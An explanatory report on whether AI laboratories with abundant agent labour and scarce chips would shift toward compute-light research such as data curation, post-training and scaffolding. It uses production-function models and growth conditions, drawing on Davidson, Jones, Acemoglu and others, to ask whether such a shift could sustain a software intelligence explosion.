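# Whether automated AI researchers would shift toward research that needs little compute

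## The question and the concepts behind it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems: thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. An automated researcher, in the full sense, is an AI system that can do most or all of what a human AI researcher does. The leading AI companies already give large parts of that work to agents, which are AI models that act over many steps, running commands and reading the output.

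Agents have multiplied research labour at AI companies faster than those companies have added chips. At the start of 2026, the average OpenAI researcher directed about half an eight-hour day of agent work each day, and the latest figure is almost six eight-hour days. Both figures come from a letter to the British prime minister from the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, as the business news site Inc. Russia reported. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts yearly growth in spending on computing power at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The gap at OpenAI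 is wide, since agent work per researcher grew about twelvefold in under a year. But the comparison is rough, because a day of agent work may be worth much less than a day of a person's work, and spending is only a stand-in for chips.

Laboratories cannot close the gap quickly by ordering more hardware. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Laboratories' compute also grew fast over the past few years partly because they started small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Once a few companies hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world makes chips. Labour, by contrast, is forecast to grow rapidly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will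 go from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents.

A laboratory in that position would have many more ideas than it could test. It might set aside those that need enormous test runs and turn to work where thinking and writing code can achieve more. Answering whether it would do this, and whether AI would keep improving if it did, requires distinguishing some concepts that are easily confused.

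### How a laboratory builds a model, and what else its chips do

Compute means computing power, which researchers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). A language model uses compute in pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training comes first and usually uses the most compute. During this stage, the model learns to predict text or other data from a huge collection. Post-training then shapes the pre-trained model, partly with worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Reasoning training is a kind of post-training that combines both techniques, and Epoch AI says it lets the model think for longer before it answers. That thinking happens during inference, when the trained model is run to produce output.

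The three-way split is a simplification. Epoch AI's staff listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They considered sorting the tasks by stage but decided against it, because writing code for experiments would have appeared under every stage and some tasks fitted none. Real training pipelines also have more steps than the stage names suggest. The stages are still useful for identifying where a gain comes from, though a researcher's daily work doesn't divide the same way.

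A laboratory has to divide its chips among four uses. It runs experiments to test ideas, mostly on models smaller than the ones it sells. It does final training runs to produce the models it releases. It also needs chips for inference, which means running trained models, both to serve customers and to run the automated researchers, which use the same kind of chip as the other work.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and the company's internal use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how much of that sum went to experiments, final runs and agents, or how it makes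 the split. It also reports that customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could have sold the compute it uses for experiments.

Economists who model automated research have begun to separate these uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has one term for the compute that runs experiments and another for the compute that runs AI models as researchers, and it treats a shortage of training compute as another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves to future research how a laboratory would divide compute among all its uses. Much of this report's question depends on that division, which theory has not settled.

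Automated researchers run on chips, but research labour can still grow faster than the supply of chips. Suppose a laboratory sets aside M chips for automated researchers and each copy needs c of them. It then has M/c researchers. Better software lowers c, or makes each copy cleverer or faster for the same c, so labour can grow a great deal while M stays the same. Software progress is improvement that comes from better algorithms, data and methods rather than more compute. People in the field often express it as a multiplier. A method with a multiplier of four gets from one chip-hour what used to take four. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the gain at a single laboratory at roughly fourfold per year, according to Hyperdimensional.

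Software progress also helps with experiments, since a training method that uses less compute allows more trials of a given kind on the same chips. It helps less with ideas that need testing near the size of the largest runs, if the company keeps expanding those runs to use all the compute it has.

### Four directions that might need little compute

A line of research is compute-light if a given gain takes a lot of labour but little research compute, which is compute used for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. It is compute-heavy if its ideas need testing in large training runs. A new network design for pre-training is often compute-heavy because its advantage over the old design may grow with the size of the run and not show up in a small one.

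Data curation, the first of four candidates for the light class, means choosing, cleaning or generating the material on which a model trains. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a typical project. A model writes many maths problems, a checking step keeps only those that pass, and the next model trains on them. The labour goes into building the generator and the checker. The method suits mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. It is much less clear that extra labour would produce good data in fields without an easy check.

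Post-training research changes the examples, rewards and practice tasks that a model is given after pre-training. One such project is building a virtual environment for reinforcement learning, which is something like a video game where a model takes actions and earns points for the outcomes. An agent can write the environment as ordinary software, but training a model in it can take much more compute because the model may go through billions of rounds, according to Transformer.

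Inference-time methods change how a trained model runs without changing the model itself. They include scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its own drafts. An inference-time project might have a model write 64 answers to each problem and then use a second program to pick the best.

The fourth candidate is design guided by interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Researchers might trace which parts of a small model retrieve facts from earlier in a document, find out why those parts fail on long documents, and change the network's design to fix the problem. The hope is that this understanding would replace many trial-and-error experiments.

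Interviews with AI researchers support some of this. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed researchers who thought compute for experiments would likely be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They also thought this labour could get considerably more insight from the same compute by designing experiments and choosing projects better. Their suggestions for working around the shortage included running smaller experiments, generating better synthetic data, and favouring improvements, such as scaffolding, that need no large experiment. These are informed opinions, though about a hypothetical situation, and they cover two of the four directions fairly directly, while the case for interpretability is more speculative.

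### Three costs under one name

"Compute-light" can refer to three amounts of compute. Trial compute is the compute needed for one experiment. Search compute is the compute needed for the whole line of work that leads to an improvement, including failed variants and any large run that confirms the successful one. Application compute is the compute needed to apply the result afterwards, in a final training run or in every answer the model gives.

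The project with 64 answers shows how much the compute needed to explore a research direction can differ from the compute needed to exploit it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trial covers 1,000 problems. It takes 64,000 model answers and no training. If the team tries 200 versions of the selecting program before it finds a good one, the search takes 12.8 million answers. If the company then uses the method for customers who ask 10 million questions a day, the model has to write 640 million answers a day instead of 10 million, and the first day's use takes fifty times as many answers as the entire search. A sensible company would reserve the method for questions hard enough to justify it. Still, research and customer use draw on the same pool of chips, so heavy use would leave fewer chips for experiments.

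Conversely, a better way of pre-training may take a long series of compute-heavy runs to find and then save compute in every later run.

Search cost is the hardest of the three to observe, because publications tend to describe the experiments that worked. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to estimate something close to it, the total FLOP used to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Such an estimate can include only recorded trials, so the real searches may have used more compute.

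The total compute needed to search for an improvement matters most when deciding where to assign researchers. A thousand small trials can use as much compute as one large trial. The compute needed to use the improvement matters when asking whether the gains can reach a finished model.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose nobody can trust a new idea until it has been tested in a run of a certain size, and a laboratory has enough chips for ten such runs a month. It can test only ten ideas a month whether it has a hundred researchers or a thousand, though the ideas would presumably be better with a thousand. Labour and compute are complements in this laboratory, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. If careful reasoning could replace some of the runs, the two would be closer to substitutes, and adding researchers would keep speeding up research without new chips.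 Economists measure how readily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

The usual formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight on compute is a, a number between 0 and 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is a parameter. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1. When ρ = 0, it is exactly 1 and the formula simplifies to K^a × L^(1 − a).

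If ρ is negative, a given amount of compute limits progress, however many researchers there are and however good they are. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the labour term drops out and progress approaches a^(1/ρ) × K, a fixed multiple of the compute.

Take a = 0.5 and start with K = L = 1, so that today's pace is 1. Hold compute fixed and multiply labour by 100. With ρ = −0.2, 100^ρ is about 0.40. The bracket is then the average of 1 and 0.40, or 0.70, and raising 0.70 to the power −5 gives a pace of about 6. The same steps for other values of ρ give these results:

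| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

Small differences in ρ matter more the further labour outgrows compute. With a hundred times the labour, research is about one and a half times as fast at a ρ of −0.2 as at −0.4, and the ceiling is more than five times as high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works through these ceilings. A ρ of −0.4 corresponds to a published estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson warns against relying on such estimates because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about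 twofold, and a laboratory full of agents would be far outside that range. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Using a single ρ treats AI research as one activity. Data curation and the design of new pre-training methods could well have different values of ρ, and Davidson argues that research would move to whichever route compute restricts least. If so, an estimate based on the past mix of projects could understate how much a reorganised laboratory would gain from its extra labour. But the argument holds only if some route has a favourable ρ and research on that route can produce useful progress.

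### How far the automation has gone

Laboratories can face this choice before they have a complete automated researcher. AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 reports that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's own assessment, agents finished 46% of such tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Agents remained weak at research judgment and at planning experiments, the skills a laboratory short of compute would most want from them. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development.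 On a similar scale that Epoch AI proposed, "leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. These figures are largely the companies' own measurements. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent research organisation, found after an 11-week investigation that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

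### Two questions

A laboratory with abundant research labour and scarce compute could move effort toward data curation, post-training, inference-time methods and interpretability-guided design. Whether that is rational depends on how much another researcher, or another chip-hour, would add in each research direction. A direction that needs little compute may still not deserve more researchers if those already working on it have made the easy improvements.

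Would research that needs little compute keep capabilities growing? A laboratory could shift to it for good reasons and still slow down, because it ran out of ideas that take little compute to test or because each gain took a huge training run to apply. Staying with compute-heavy research could also be the right choice. One idea that produces gains only in large runs may be worth more than a hundred that produce gains in small ones. In that case, the best use of a vast research staff might be to choose carefully the few large runs the chips allow.

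## Economic theory: how a laboratory would divide its researchers and compute

The argument that a laboratory would keep doing compute-heavy research depends on the claim that thinking cannot replace experiments. If that is right, even a laboratory with an enormous research staff learns only as fast as its chips can run tests, and moving researchers between projects helps little.

### The compute-bottleneck objection

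Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* objects to the idea of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. In this loop, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that such a loop might be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input to progress. It thinks this condition is probably false, because research also needs data from experiments, which require compute. If insight and data are complements, the loop speeds up only until the laboratory runs short of compute and has to obtain more chips.

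The evidence for this is indirect. Among the software fields that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, although an influx of money and talent could have driven both. Epoch AI also points out that programming libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without causing an explosion of progress. It acknowledges that this is more relevant to how research tasks depend on one another than to whether labour can replace experiments. Its only figure for the elasticity is the 0.7 from American manufacturing, which it thinks would stop the loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI calls the evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research, but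 its default view is that acceleration from software alone is unlikely.

In an April 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson treats the ceilings in the constant-elasticity formula as maximum speeds for software progress, with equal weights on labour and compute. He understood economists' estimates of ρ to range from −1.2 to −0.15, and calculated maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. The table gives his figures and the growth in labour that would take a laboratory halfway to each maximum under the same formula.

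| ρ | Maximum speed, relative to today | Labour needed to reach half of it, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 1× (today's pace is already half) |
| −0.5 | 4× | 6× |
| −0.4 | 6× | 17× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 14,000× |
| −0.15 | 102× | 2.5 million× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 280 billion× |
| 0 | no maximum | |

At a ρ of −0.4, a laboratory would run into the limit almost as soon as it had automated its researchers. At −0.1, the limit still exists in theory, but no laboratory would get near it.

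These maximum speeds also depend heavily on the assumption that compute and labour have equal weights. With today's inputs set to 1, the weight on compute is the percentage by which progress speeds up when compute rises by 1%. If ρ is −0.4, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the maximum from 6 times today's pace to 2.4 times, while reducing it to 0.3 raises the maximum to 20 times. So a laboratory would need to know how much compute limits its progress now, as well as how readily labour can replace compute.

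Researchers still ask for more compute, which is another difficulty for a low ρ. The formula is symmetric, so at −0.4 and equal weights a laboratory with today's researchers and unlimited chips would also reach only six times today's pace. Research compute has grown far more than research staff since the early 2010s, so if the two were such poor substitutes, extra compute should have almost stopped helping by now.

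A defender of the objection can answer that we should count experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than raw compute, because progress depends on those experiments. Their number has not exploded, since the largest runs have grown too. Davidson replies that the world can now run considerably fewer of them than ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so on this view progress should have slowed. His reply seems strong against the claim that these experiments are the only bottleneck, but weaker against the claim that they matter a good deal, since more and better researchers could have made up for the decline. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the two ways of counting.

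### Davidson's reply: several routes to better AI

Davidson has several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that estimates from factories measure what happens when a firm adds workers, whereas automated researchers could also become smarter and think faster. He cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern an improvement in researchers' ability, which the factory estimates leave out.

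He also finds the maximum speeds implied by those estimates too low. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on what AI researchers told him and on what abundant labour could do. For example, it could stop hopeless experiments early and optimise every part of the software, and a washing-machine factory has few similar opportunities. He therefore judges that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, but he has not measured it, and he says that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum speed.

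The argument that matters most for the choice between research directions is that AI can improve by several routes. With a negative ρ, the constant-elasticity formula treats progress as a chain that fails at its weakest link. Davidson suggests thinking of the strongest link instead. Small experiments might predict the results of large ones, researchers might design much more informative experiments, scaffolding might go a very long way, or models might generate the data that trains better models. Each route has its own ρ, and in his words "we'll ultimately use whichever has the most favourable value". On this view, the objection succeeds only if compute limits every route.

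Of the routes he lists, scaffolding and data generation are alternatives to compute-heavy research, while better experimental design and prediction from small tests reduce the compute that such research needs. A laboratory that still needs new pre-training methods could benefit from better experiments even if scaffolding could not replace those methods.

All this makes Davidson more optimistic than the manufacturing figures alone would, but not confident. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, in under a year and without new hardware, AI software could improve as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would allow.

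### Why substitution may be easier in the long run

Davidson supports the idea of switching routes with an argument from the economist Charles Jones's *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003). Jones noted that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. But steady growth alongside ever cheaper equipment seems to require an elasticity of exactly 1. He proposed that the elasticity could be below 1 in the short run and 1 in the long run. A production technique suits a particular mix of inputs, so if the mix changes while the technique stays the same, the extra input adds little. Given time, people discover techniques that suit the new mix. The long-run elasticity depends on how easily they can find them.

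In *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, Jones (2004) derived this from the discovery of ideas. Suppose technique i turns K units of capital and L units of labour into output equal to the smaller of b_i × K and a_i × L. Within that technique, labour cannot replace capital. But a firm that has discovered many techniques can pick whichever produces the most from the inputs it has.

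Jones assumed that each discovery draws a and b at random from independent Pareto distributions, in which very large values are rare but not vanishingly so. The chance that a exceeds some high level x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the chance that b does so falls in proportion to x^(−β). After N attempts at discovery, the expected output of the best technique is proportional to

(N × K^β × L^α)^(1/(α + β))

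The elasticity of substitution in this formula is 1. More labour always raises output, even though every single technique has a rigid limit.

A "technique" in an AI laboratory would be a way of organising research, such as giving each team enough compute for one medium-sized run a week. With a hundred times the labour, the laboratory would look for a technique that suits many researchers and few chips. The gain would depend on β, which measures how rare good compute-saving techniques are. If α and β are equal, a hundredfold rise in labour makes research 10 times as fast. If β is four times α, it makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Extra labour can therefore have a weak effect on the speed of research even when that speed has no maximum.

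Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. That may be right for changes that need only new software, but researchers also have to test a new way of doing research. To find out whether small experiments predict the results of large ones, a laboratory must train some large models, and extra researchers do little to shorten that training.

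Evidence from the wider economy also supports Davidson less than it appears to. He notes that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher. But Jones reported a warning from another economist, Pol Antràs, that elasticity estimates close to 1 typically come from time-series studies that ignore technological change, and that this omission biases the estimates towards 1. Jones also derived his own long-run value from an assumption about how ideas are distributed rather than measuring it.

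### Two research directions with one stock of chips

The firm in Jones's model makes a single product, so it can use any technique that increases output. A laboratory that moves from pre-training research to scaffolding gets a different kind of improvement from the one it gave up. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how well one kind of improvement can substitute for the other.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. A laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 units of research compute, and it divides them between a compute-heavy direction and a compute-light one:

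Heavy output = L^0.3 × K^0.7

Light output = L^0.8 × K^0.2

Here L and K are the researchers and compute assigned to that direction. A 10% increase in a direction's compute raises output by about 7% in the heavy direction and about 2% in the light one. The elasticity between labour and compute is 1 within each direction, so neither direction has a maximum speed of its own.

Now the number of researchers rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 100. The laboratory divides its researchers and compute to make total progress as fast as possible. The table gives the best division before and after the rise for three ways the two outputs might combine.

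| How the outputs combine | Heavy direction's share of compute | Heavy direction's share of researchers | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 77% → 0% | 26% → 0% | 5.5× |
| They multiply, with equal weights (a Cobb-Douglas product) | 78% → 78% | 27% → 27% | 3.5× |
| The smaller one limits the total | 78% → 94% | 28% → 62% | 2.9× |

With the same shortage of chips, how a laboratory should divide its resources depends on how the outputs of compute-heavy research and other research combine. If the outputs add, the laboratory should abandon compute-heavy research. If the smaller output limits the total, it should give compute-heavy research nearly all the compute and most of the researchers. In a third case, it should keep that research's share unchanged. If the laboratory instead assigned the new researchers in the old proportions, progress would rise 4.2-fold rather than 5.5-fold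 in the first case, and 2.0-fold rather than 2.9-fold in the second.

If the outputs add, only their total matters to the laboratory. At the start, each heavy researcher works with about 2.9 units of compute and each light researcher with about 0.31. New researchers are most useful in the light direction, but each needs 0.31 units of compute, and all the compute is already in use. Moving one researcher from heavy to light work frees about 2.6 units, enough for eight newcomers. By the time the staff has doubled to 200, only 14 researchers and 42 units of compute remain in the heavy direction, and its output has fallen by 45%. When the staff reaches about 320, no researchers remain in the heavy direction.

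If the smaller output limits the total, extra researchers make light output plentiful, but most of it is useless without heavy output to match. The laboratory therefore assigns more researchers to the heavy direction, even though each achieves little with so few chips, and gives them the compute that the light direction can most easily spare. Multiplying the two outputs is exactly between these cases. A 1% rise in either output then always speeds up total progress by 0.5%, however plentiful that output has become, so the laboratory has no reason to change the proportions of researchers and compute it gives each direction.

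In general, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two directions, which is separate from the elasticity between labour and compute within each. Let s be the percentage by which total progress rises when heavy output rises by 1%. In this example the heavy direction should get 0.7s/(0.2 + 0.5s) of the compute, which increases with s. Abundant labour makes heavy output scarce relative to light output. This lowers s if the elasticity between the directions is above 1, because the laboratory can largely do without the scarce output, and raises s if the elasticity is below 1. The invented exponents affect how far the shares move, but which way they move depends only on whether this elasticity is above or below 1.

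Davidson's argument therefore depends on whether research routes can replace one another. If they can, the route with the most favourable ρ eventually dominates, but if they need one another, the route with the least favourable ρ limits the rest. If the compute-heavy direction had a ρ of −0.4, there would be a maximum speed for that direction. In the case where the smaller output limits the total, there would also be a maximum speed for the whole laboratory, however easily labour replaced compute elsewhere.

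### Three older results about the same choice

Rybczynski (1955), in *Factor Endowment and Relative Commodity Prices*, studied a similar problem for a whole economy, with two inputs and two industries that use them in different proportions. If the supply of one input grows and the rate at which one product trades off against the other stays the same, the industry that relies more on the growing input expands and the other shrinks in absolute terms. The laboratory whose outputs add meets this condition, because one unit of heavy output is always worth one unit of light output. Its heavy direction therefore shrinks as its staff grows.

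Rybczynski then let demand respond. The product that relies on the growing input always becomes cheaper relative to the other, but the mix of products can shift either way or stay the same, depending on what people want more of as they grow richer. In a laboratory, the finished model's requirements take the place of consumer demand. Abundant research labour therefore need not shrink compute-heavy research, although the first half of his paper, taken alone, implies that it would.

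Acemoglu and Guerrieri (2008), in *Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth*, modelled an economy in which capital accumulates and one sector uses it more intensively. That sector's output rises relative to the other's, but capital and labour shift towards the other sector. In a laboratory the accumulating input is research labour, so the output of compute-light research would grow faster than that of compute-heavy research, while researchers and chips moved towards the heavy work. The illustration shows this pattern when the elasticity of substitution between the two directions is 0.5. Light output starts equal to heavy output and ends almost twice as large, while the heavy direction's share of compute rises from 78% to 87% and its share of researchers from 27% to 42%.

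A laboratory's results are therefore a poor guide to where it puts its effort. It could announce more and more improvements in data and scaffolding while moving its people and chips towards pre-training.

A laboratory can also work on its own research methods. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) examines which inputs new technology will favour and identifies two opposing forces. The price effect encourages inventions for scarce inputs, because what those inputs produce is expensive. The market size effect encourages inventions for abundant inputs, because more users can adopt them. Acemoglu used this framework to explain why new technologies favoured unskilled workers around 1800 and skilled workers in the later twentieth century. His lecture slides, *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2016), state that under fairly broad conditions, a rise in the relative supply of an input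 always leads to technology biased towards that input.

In a laboratory full of agents, the market size effect favours tools that every agent can use, and the price effect favours methods that get more information from each chip-hour. If labour and compute are complements, a chip-saving method is biased towards labour, because it relieves the shortage of compute that limits the researchers. At a ρ of −0.4, doubling what each chip-hour yields raises the value of another researcher by about a third relative to the value of another chip. A laboratory could therefore respond to scarce compute by reducing the amount that compute-heavy research needs, while continuing to do that research. The comparison with Acemoglu's model is loose, since his inventors sell to a market and a laboratory has only its managers' sense of what a chip-hour is worth.

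### Whether AI research directions replace or need one another

Software improvements multiply, which gives some support to the case where outputs add. If better data doubles what a chip-hour achieves and a better network design doubles it again, the total gain is fourfold, and a larger gain from one could make up for a smaller gain from the other. When factors multiply, their growth rates add, so a laboratory's pace of improvement is the sum of what each research direction contributes, as long as the gains are independent.

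These directions may not be independent. Post-training might mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. In that case, work on examples and rewards would yield less and less until somebody produced a better base model. The directions could then substitute for one another for a year or two, while a laboratory got what it could from its current model, and depend on one another after that. A laboratory that dismantled its pre-training research because of the early gains would have made a serious mistake.

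The illustration also leaves out that improvements become harder to find as a laboratory puts more people on the same kind of project. This is a reason to keep some people on compute-heavy work, even where the outputs of the two kinds of research add together. It weakens the case for a complete move to low-compute research more than the case for a partial one.

### When the laboratory chooses how much compute it has

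The analysis so far has treated research compute as fixed when labour is added, but automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Davidson uses an extreme example to show that labour could in principle replace compute entirely. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't think this is feasible, and it wouldn't save any chips, because the researchers' mental arithmetic would also run on chips.

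Suppose a laboratory starts with half its chips on experiments and half running researchers, and that ρ is −0.4 with equal weights. Better software then lets each chip run 100 times as many researchers. If the laboratory leaves the chips where they are, it has 100 times the labour, and progress is 3.9 times as fast. It can do better by moving chips from researchers to experiments. With σ as the elasticity of substitution, a as the weight on compute and c as the chips needed for each researcher, the best division is

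chips for experiments ÷ chips for researchers = (a/(1 − a))^σ × c^(σ − 1)

When c falls to a hundredth of its old value, the best share for experiments rises from 50% to 79%. The laboratory then has 42 times its original labour, instead of the 100 times it would have if the share stayed at 50%. It also has 1.6 times its original research compute, and progress is 4.9 times as fast.

The answer reverses if labour and compute are good substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the laboratory should put 99% of its chips into running researchers. Each researcher would then have very little compute for experiments, but because the laboratory chose to divide its chips that way. A high ratio of agents to experimental compute therefore does not by itself show that a shortage of chips is holding a laboratory back.

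Instead of shifting to compute-light work, a laboratory could buy more chips. In the two-direction illustration, the laboratory would at first give up about 0.8 researchers for one more unit of compute. After its staff has grown tenfold, it would give up 2.5 if the two directions' outputs add, 8 if they multiply and 15 if the smaller one limits the total. So the harder it is for a laboratory to substitute compute-light work, the more reason it has to buy compute.

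Over a few months, a laboratory has little choice about its total compute, because companies order capacity more than a year ahead. It can still move chips from serving customers to research, but it loses revenue by doing so. Over several years, research compute depends on how much the company is willing to spend. If a laboratory expanded its research compute as fast as its research labour, scarcity would give it no reason to shift toward research that needs less compute. The leading laboratories cannot all do this if labour grows faster than the world can make chips, though one of them might by outbidding the others.

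## Economic theory: whether progress from cheap experiments can sustain itself

Moving researchers to work that needs little compute may speed up a laboratory immediately, but the gain might not last. As software improves, the same chips can run more automated researchers, but the remaining ideas become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra researchers more than offset the extra difficulty.

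### The growth condition

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden weigh these two effects with a standard formula from growth economics in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Let A be the level of software, L research labour and K research compute. Leaving out a constant, software grows at the rate

g = (L^a × K^(1 − a))^λ × A^(−β)

Here a is the weight on labour, whereas in the earlier formulas it was the weight on compute. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, so a fixed amount of compute doesn't cap the speed.

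Suppose AI systems do all the research and the laboratory's chips stay the same. K is then a constant and can be ignored. If software that is twice as good lets the chips run twice as many researchers, L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(aλ) × A^(−β), or

A^(aλ − β)

Growth accelerates if aλ is greater than β, which is the same as

a × λ/β > 1

Economists call λ/β the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The table applies the condition to three hypothetical research directions, with λ set to 0.6.

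| Direction | a | λ/β | a × λ/β | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Growth rate after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-light | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 88% | 3.5× |
| Compute-heavy | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 109% | 0.4× |
| Compute-light, ideas run out faster | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 105% | 0.6× |

With equal returns, research that needs little compute speeds up and research that needs a lot slows down. But compute-light research also slows down if its ideas run out fast enough. It needs returns above 1.25 to keep accelerating, while compute-heavy research needs returns above 3.3. A laboratory would therefore have to know how quickly it will exhaust the good ideas in data curation or scaffolding, as well as how little compute that work takes.

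Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software efficient enough to run a second researcher on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish them in 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. The threshold is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

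A direction that fails the condition can still produce a lot of progress. Davidson and Houlden model full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. If greater numbers and greater speed count equally, the compute-heavy direction in the table would jump to 3.4 times its old pace and then slow down, returning to the old pace only after software had improved 27,000-fold. That is about nine years of progress at threefold a year. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary for judging whether capabilities would keep growing, because it tests whether growth keeps accelerating without more chips.

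### If better software makes experiments cheaper

The derivation assumes that a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Davidson disputed this in his earlier note for Forethought. He argued that doubling an algorithm's efficiency doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, if the models in those experiments stay equally capable.

To put this into the formula, replace K with the number of useful experiments, K × A^e. The exponent e is 0 if better software adds no useful experiments, and 1 if doubling the software doubles them. The condition becomes

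(a + (1 − a)e) × λ/β > 1

| Direction | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-light, λ/β = 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Compute-heavy, λ/β = 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Compute-light, λ/β = 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

Reducing the compute that experiments need helps the compute-heavy direction most. That direction meets the condition once e exceeds 0.29, so tenfold better software has to allow only about twice as many useful experiments. When e is 1, the weight on labour no longer matters and the two directions with equal returns do equally well. Davidson's argument therefore makes sustained progress more likely and also weakens the case for leaving compute-heavy research.

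Reducing the compute each experiment needs matters even more if labour and compute are complements. In that case, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and growth depends only on the number of experiments. The condition becomes e × λ/β > 1 for every research direction, and if e is 0, progress eventually slows in all of them.

One objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. If so, e would be 0 again. If each such experiment takes 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run a hundred at once, however good its software is.

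Extrapolating from smaller experiments would raise e further. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is encouraging, but predicting how one design will perform at scale is easier than predicting which of two designs will perform better, especially if one design's advantage appears only in large runs.

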